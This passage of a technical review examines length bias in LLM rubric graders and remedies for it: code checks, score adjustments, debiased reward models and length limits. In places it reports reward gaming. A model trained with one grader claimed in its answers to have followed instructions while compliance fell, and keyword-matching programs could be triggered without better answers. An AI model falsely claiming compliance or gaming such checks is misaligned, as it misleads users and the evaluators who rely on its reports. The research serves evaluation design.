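Small errors compound under this rule. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

When the grader read the same ten checks as a single paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. Asgari and colleagues think that a grader reading the checks together does not fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference. This leniency was correct here because the annotators had accepted such inferences, but it would be wrong for criterion B, where a missing dose is a clear omission.

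Whether the checks were written as a list or a paragraph did not always matter. On another task, judging reports about security flaws in simulated cloud systems, the grader passed 95.8% of correct reports when the handwritten checks were a list and 97.9% when they were a paragraph. All these results are pass-or-fail decisions on whole outputs. Under a weighted sum, an output that wrongly failed one check would lose only that check's points.

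A language model can do the splitting, but someone should check its work against human labels. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review a handwritten rubric without labels, the model added requirements that the task did not include, such as advice on fixing the flaws. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Such requirements would also favour longer reports, which have more room for unrequested advice.

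### Checks that run as code

A program can check some criteria without a language model having to judge them. ReVeR's grader can write short Python programs to count words, look for forbidden terms or check a format. In one example from Liu and Wang, a user wanted a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appeared at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and preferred the response with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a grader that reads both responses without running code, preferred the one with 13 in all three repeats, regardless of the order in which it saw them.

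Checking with code also makes a grader less likely to reward an answer for claiming to have followed the instructions. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several graders and then tested it on 541 prompts with checkable instructions. After training with Rubric-ARM, 56 answers ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. The share of answers that followed all their instructions fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. After training with ReVeR, at most two answers made such a claim.

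A claim of compliance can mislead a reader but not code that counts words. But the lack of code doesn't fully explain these claims, because training with Rubric-RM, another grader that runs no code, produced only one.

Programs can fail too. In the examples that Liu and Wang used to train ReVeR's grader, 29.1% of program calls crashed or ran out of time, so the final system allows up to three attempts. They also cannot judge meaning. For criterion B, a program could reject an answer that contains no amount, but it could not easily determine whether "500 mg" is a single dose, a daily maximum or the dose of another drug.

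Dhole and colleagues went further and had language models translate whole rubrics into programs, so the grading itself needed no language model. The criteria were broad qualities such as completeness or cogency. The table shows how often each method chose the better of two answers.

| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B applying the written criteria | 52% | 76% | 62% |
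| Best of nine sets of programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The fastest programs ran about 192 times as fast as the Qwen grader. But the best set differed between benchmarks, and on HealthBench the nine sets ranged from 40% to 53%. The Qwen baseline was also weak. On ArgQuality, the smaller Qwen3-14B reached 90% when it scored each quality from 1 to 10 instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts.

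Some of the programs reward length directly. GPT-5.5's program for cogency adds a point, out of 10, if an argument has at least 40 words. Its program for handling objections adds a point at 70 words and deducts one below 35. Claude Sonnet 4.6's program for the completeness of health answers gives 3 of 20 points for reaching 80 words, unless the user asked for a brief answer.

Keyword checks can have the same effect. GPT-5.5's cogency program gives 2 points for a conclusion and accepts the word "so", among other signs, as evidence of one. But it searches for those letters anywhere in the text, so "some" or "also" earns the points too. Longer texts are more likely to contain any given string by accident. A developer can see this bias and delete the faulty line, which is impossible with a bias inside a language model. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn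 to trigger the checks without improving its answers.

### Removing text before grading

Another approach, suggested in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to cut all responses to a fixed length before grading them. This limits the opportunities for a false match, but it also removes whatever comes last. A long answer can therefore lose credit it deserves for giving the paracetamol dose in its final paragraph, or avoid a penalty it deserves for ending with advice to skip warfarin.

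Removing only redundant text should be safer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes ConCISE, a measure of conciseness that produces shortened versions of an answer by rewriting, extracting and pruning. A language model then checks that the meaning and named entities are preserved. The method estimates how redundant an answer is, but a developer could also grade a shortened version. No published study appears to have tested whether grading a shortened version makes verdicts more accurate.

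Shortening the answer before grading would probably help only a little. Graders already handle plain repetition fairly well, and a passing remark about paracetamol is not redundant, so it would probably remain in the shortened answer. Rewriting could create a false positive if "many people take paracetamol" became "take paracetamol". Deleting whole sentences avoids that risk. The grader would still need the original answer for any criterion about verbosity.

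*Dr.Credit* (2026) grades the steps of research agents, scoring each retrieved source from 0 to 2 for what it adds to the evidence already found. It leaves repeated information in place, but a source gets 0 if it repeats confirmed information or shares the topic without offering a concrete, usable fact. The rule about shared topics would be more useful for grading answers than the rule about repetition, because an ordinary presence criterion already gives credit only once for repeated content.

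### Changing the grader itself

Replacing a weak grader has a clearer measured benefit than any of these prompt changes, as Mahmoud and colleagues' error rates and training runs show. *One Bias After Another* (2026) instead tried to remove length bias from five existing reward models, which score answers for use in training. It tested whether each model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correct solution was concise in some pairs and verbose in others.

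| Reward model | Concise solution correct: before | After | Verbose solution correct: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

Before the correction, the first four models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, which suggests a bias toward short answers. The correction improved their accuracy on those pairs, significantly for three of them, and barely reduced it when the correct solution was concise.

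DeBERTa, an older type of model, had the opposite bias. The correction made its accuracy nearly equal on the two kinds of pair, but both figures were then below the 50% expected from guessing. Its choices had apparently depended on length and little else.

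## Adjusting scores for length

Developers can also correct the scores afterwards without changing the grader. A *length-adjusted score* is a rubric score that a formula lowers if the answer is longer than a reference length and raises if it is shorter. The formula uses only the score and the length, so anyone can apply it to published results without grading the answers again. It corrects the score of the whole answer but not the verdicts on individual criteria.

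### A fixed deduction per character

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for two models released that August, gives length-adjusted scores for HealthBench and three related benchmarks. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of the original, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional contains requests from clinicians.

Let *s* be the ordinary score on a scale from 0 to 1, *L* the length of the final answer in characters, and *k* the deduction per character. Then

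$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - k\,(L-2000)$$

The adjustment subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. To set *k*, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how scores rose with length. The resulting *k* differs greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | *k* (per character) | Points per 500 characters | Loss for a 4,000-character answer |
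|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 0.0000598 | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.0000040 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

On Professional, an answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the reference length, so it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or 7.1 points out of 100. On Hard, an answer of 4,100 characters loses 16.5 points and one of 1,700 characters gains 2.4. A model that averages 4,100 characters on Hard therefore needs an unadjusted score about 19 points higher than that of a model averaging 1,700 to tie with it after the adjustment.

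The slope is nearly 20 times as steep on Hard as on Consensus, probably because the models' scores have more room to rise on Hard. OpenAI's four models score around 95% on Consensus before any adjustment, so longer answers can hardly raise their scores. On Hard they score between 18% and 27%, which leaves many unmet criteria that a longer answer might meet, or that a grader might wrongly mark as met.

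### What the adjustment does to published results

The system card gives both scores and the average length for each model. GPT-5.5 Instant is the model that the two GPT-5.6 models replaced.

| Benchmark | Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
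| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,794 | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,523 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,450 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 Instant | 2,775 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,920 | 46.8 | 44.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,894 | 56.6 | 54.0 |

On HealthBench, the adjustment moves Luna from 0.2 points below GPT-5.5 Instant to 1.9 points above it. OpenAI reports that Luna improved on every evaluation, but on HealthBench this is true only of the adjusted scores. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant grows from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two-thirds of its adjusted lead comes from writing shorter answers. On Professional, where Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant write answers of about the same length, the adjustment hardly changes Sol's lead (15.9 points before, 15.6 after).

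OpenAI's reasons for adjusting scores for length do not depend on grader error. In its system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer may be better if it adds valuable information, but notes that length also gives more chances to meet rewarded criteria, and that unnecessary length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. On this view, the adjusted score estimates how a model would do if it wrote about as much as its competitors, and credit that any model could earn by writing more is not evidence of a better model.

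That argument holds only if the slope is the same for every model. OpenAI estimated its slopes only on its own models, and another company's model might gain more or less from each extra character.

### How to estimate the slope

Zhao and colleagues decided on their adjustment before evaluating any models, and they describe each step. They started from four slopes, one for each of two models at each of two levels (short clinical scenarios and laboratory cases). The slopes came from their experiment with concise, ordinary and detailed instructions, which used a random third of the questions at each level.

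They averaged the two models' slopes at each level, which gave 0.0000607 per character for the short scenarios and 0.0000544 for the laboratory cases. They then averaged those two figures to get the final slope, β = 0.0000575. They would have set a negative result to zero so that the formula could never reward length.

The reference length *L*₀ is the median length of the ten evaluated models' ordinary answers, which was 1,151 characters for the short scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory cases. An answer with a safety-critical error still scores zero. For any other answer,

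$$s_{\text{adj}} = \max\bigl(0,\; s-\beta\,(L-L_0)\bigr)$$

The choice of reference length has little effect on the ranking, because a different *L*₀ would move nearly every answer's score by the same amount. But it does affect comparisons over time. If later models write longer answers, a median recalculated from those answers would rise, and the same answer would lose fewer points than before. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the reference length at 2,000 characters.

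Adjusted scores cannot fall below zero, which limits the penalty for long answers that already score badly. The slope alone would subtract 0.115 from an answer that scores 0.05 and runs 2,000 characters over the reference length, but the lower bound limits the loss to 0.05. There is no upper bound, so an excellent short answer can score above 1.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the scores of all ten models on all the open-ended questions.

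| Level | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scenarios | Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Short scenarios | Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| Short scenarios | Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Short scenarios | Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Laboratory cases | OpenEvidence | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| Laboratory cases | Baichuan-M4 | 0.374 | 0.386 |
| Laboratory cases | Kimi-K3 | 0.345 | 0.358 |

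On the laboratory cases, the ten models stayed in the same order. On the short scenarios, Kimi-K3 rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen and Doubao, and GPT-5.6-sol replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro in fifth place. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.93.

Zhao and colleagues warn that they estimated the slope on two models and applied it to all ten. They therefore use the adjusted scores to check how sensitive the results are to length, and do not claim to have removed its influence. The two models' slopes on the short scenarios differed by almost a factor of two, so a single slope cannot be right for both.

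The uncertainty about the slope matters less for comparing Doubao and Kimi than for some other comparisons. The size of the adjustments implies that Doubao's answers to the short scenarios were roughly 1,000 characters longer than Kimi's. Doubao led by 0.011 before the adjustment, so any slope above about 0.00001 per character puts Kimi ahead, and the lowest of the four estimates is four times that. Neither model was used to estimate the slope, so the new order could still be wrong, but only if length raises their scores far less than it raises those of DeepSeek and Qwen.

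A slope from one benchmark or language should not be applied to another. Zhao and colleagues' answers are in Chinese, which fits more content into each character than English does, so their figure is not comparable to OpenAI's. On some tasks, higher scores do not require longer answers. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small Qwen model on rubric scores for following complex instructions. On the prompts they used to choose the best version of the model, its score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its average answer became a third shorter.

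### Comparing systems at a common length

*NoeVera* estimates the effect of length from ordinary answers, without asking any system to write more or less. For each system, it fits a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some tasks being harder than others. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the system's score on run *j* of task *i*, and *L*ᵢⱼ is the answer's length in words, then

$$s_{ij} = a + u_i + b\log L_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

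Here *u*ᵢ is the difference specific to task *i*, *b* is the effect of length, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. The adjusted score is the regression's prediction for a 1,240-word answer on an average task.

Because the regression uses the logarithm of length, doubling a response from 620 to 1,240 words counts as much as doubling it from 1,240 to 2,480. This fits the idea that the first few paragraphs add more than later ones. OpenAI's formula instead gives every character the same weight. The regression also fits a separate slope for each system.

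The adjustment hardly changed the results. Length and score were only weakly related, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.22 on the benchmark's three groups of tasks. But a small adjustment doesn't prove that length has little effect. The adjustment will be small for any system whose answers average about 1,240 words, however steep the slope, and *NoeVera* does not report each system's average length.

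The estimates also rest on less informative data than a verbosity experiment provides. Each system answered each task three times with the same instructions, so its answers to a given task may have differed little in length. Most of the variation in length would then be between tasks, where an answer may be long because the task called for it.

Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier regression method as a precedent, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues. It corrects pairwise preferences, not rubric scores, by estimating how often a grader would prefer one model's answers to another's if both were equally long.

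### Earned and unearned credit

None of these formulas can tell deserved credit from grader error. As before, *c* is real coverage, and *m* and *f* are the rates at which the grader misses met criteria and accepts unmet ones. When an answer gets slightly longer, its expected score changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx (1-m-f)\,\Delta c + (1-c)\,\Delta f - c\,\Delta m$$

The first term is the gain from better coverage, and the other two are the effects of changes in the grader's error rates. A slope estimated from scores and lengths measures only the sum of the three. The adjustment removes deserved credit if the whole gain comes from coverage, and is about right on average if it all comes from false positives.

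A length adjustment can still be wrong for individual answers, as the warfarin rubric shows. Suppose the short warning about bleeding is 1,000 characters long and three longer answers are 3,000 each. The longer answers all include the same warning, and none suggests stopping warfarin.

| Answer | Correct score | Score from the verdicts | Adjusted, Professional slope | Adjusted, Hard slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
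| Short warning | 55.6% | 55.6% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Warning and irrelevant paragraphs | 55.6% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Paracetamol mentioned without a dose, wrongly credited | 55.6% | 100% | 97.1% | 92.2% |
| Paracetamol recommended with the maximum dose | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 92.2% |

The false positive adds 44 points to the third answer's score, and the adjustment removes 3 or 8 of them. The fourth answer loses the same number of points, although it earned all its credit. The adjustment also leaves the grader's wrong verdict on criterion B in the record, where it will mislead a developer who uses the verdicts to see what a model omits.

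The formula is better suited to irrelevant text, such as the paragraphs in the second answer, because it counts characters exactly and a grader may not notice that an answer is too long. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of the answers in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It recognised 70% of the answers labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model had generated the labels along with the conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source grading framework does not explicitly correct for verbosity bias, and they suggest length-controlled evaluation as one way to do so.

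Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes a useful sentence as much as a useless one of the same length. If an answer tells the warfarin patient in 150 characters to avoid St John's wort, it loses 0.4 points on Professional and 1.2 on Hard, and no criterion in the rubric rewards the warning to offset the loss. Length adjustment therefore lowers the score for useful content that the rubric's author did not foresee, which would not affect an ordinary rubric score.

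Length adjustment can reward very short answers too much. Under OpenAI's formula, as its system card describes it, an empty answer to a question on Hard would get 15.7 points for brevity. GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 17.8 on Hard before adjustment. In Zhao and colleagues' laboratory cases, an empty answer would get 0.099, more than half the weakest model's unadjusted score. Refusals and failed responses would also benefit. A benchmark could prevent this by withholding the bonus either from answers shorter than the reference length or from answers that meet no criteria.

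### A system rewritten to fit the formula

When a benchmark deducts points for length, developers can raise their scores by shortening answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report doing this in *MDIA*. MDIA is a medical system in which several AI agents, built on Google's Gemini models, look up evidence, reason about the case, write the answer and check it. On the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional, its answers averaged 4,383 characters, for which the benchmark's formula deducts about 7 points.

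Before changing anything, Cruz and Rey-Blanco looked at how scores varied with length.

| Length of answer (characters) | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 0.71 |

They give no average for answers between 3,000 and 4,000 characters. Above 5,000, they report, the deduction outweighs the gain from meeting more criteria.

They do not say whether these averages already include the deduction, and the case for shorter answers depends on this. If the averages exclude it, subtracting the deduction for the middle of each length range gives about 0.67 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.64 for those of 4,000 to 5,000, so the shorter answers score higher. If the averages include it, the longer answers score higher even with the deduction.

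On either reading, the relationship does not look linear. The average rises by 0.21 from the shortest group to the second shortest, but by only 0.03 from the second shortest to the longest group shown. However, the groups contain different cases, and some of the shortest answers may be refusals or failures that would have scored badly at any length.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco then told the agent that writes the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the agent that checks it to cut the body of the text to 3,000. The instructions were to remove filler and introductory sentences but keep doses, thresholds, warning signs and possible diagnoses. The average length fell to 2,789 characters.

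| Grader | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.677 | 0.659 |

The score given by GPT-5.4, the benchmark's standard grader, rose by 0.011, less than half the standard error of about 0.023 that Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate for MDIA's score. They attribute the gain mainly to a drop of 0.047 in the deduction.

That explanation implies that the shorter answers met fewer of the criteria. If the GPT-5.4 scores include the deduction, adding it back gives about 0.687 before the change and 0.650 after it. The rubric score therefore fell by nearly four points, but the smaller deduction more than offset the drop. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the limit removed no important clinical content because the number of answers scoring zero fell slightly, from 83 to 80. But that count does not include answers that lost one or two criteria and still met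 others.

The shorter answers may have lost credit because cutting 1,600 characters removed required facts, or because it removed loosely related passages that GPT-5.4 had mistaken for them. Gemini's score also fell, so the decline was not unique to GPT-5.4, but the same passages could have misled both graders. No clinicians compared the two versions, so the shorter answers could have been more useful despite meeting fewer criteria.

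Cruz and Rey-Blanco criticise the deduction, although they benefited from it. They argue that it can penalise references, caveats and patient-specific warnings, all of which may belong in a clinical answer. They recommend asking clinicians how quality changes with length, testing whether the benefit of length levels off, and excluding references and supplementary material from the character count. They also object that OpenAI sells models that compete on its own benchmark, and want the company to publish the individual answers and grading details so that others can check the comparison.

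The formula also lets responses gain from false positives, as a length penalty does in training. On Professional, a passage that gains credit for a criterion worth 5% of the positive points raises the adjusted score if it is shorter than about 1,700 characters. On Hard, the limit is about 640 characters, which is still enough for a full paragraph.

### Length limits and comparisons at equal length

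Instead of cutting off finished answers, a benchmark could set a maximum length and give it to every model in advance. This is fairer because each model would have to select what to include, and the grader would judge the text that a reader would see.

A length limit doesn't require estimating a slope, and it doesn't penalize useful detail that fits within it. But answers of 1,000 and 2,900 characters would count the same under a limit of 3,000, so models would still have an incentive to fill the space. A single limit also suits some questions better than others, because the warfarin question needs a few sentences while a request to compare several treatments may need pages. And a limit doesn't prevent false positives in the text that remains.

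Another option is to compare models whose answers are already about equally long, as two models' answers almost are in the OpenAI results on HealthBench Professional. Sol's answers average 2,894 characters, only 4% more than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol leads by 15.9 points before any adjustment. At OpenAI's slope, the difference in length accounts for about 0.3 points. Even if the true slope were ten times as steep, Sol would lead by more than 12 points. Its lead on the original HealthBench is much less certain, because most of that lead depends on the slope being right.

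Two models can have the same average answer length but differ on individual questions. One might write long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones, while the other does the reverse. A stricter comparison would match answers by length on each question, but using only the questions where both models wrote similar amounts could leave out those on which they differ most.

Running each model at several verbosity settings allows a comparison at equal length without dropping questions. Suppose model A scores 40% with answers of 1,500 characters and 46% with answers of 3,500, while model B scores 45% at 2,500. Linear interpolation gives A about 43% at 2,500 characters, so B leads by about two points at equal length. This method uses A's own slope instead of one estimated from other models, but it requires at least twice as many answers from A. The scores still come from the grader,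 so B's lead could reflect better coverage or more false positives.
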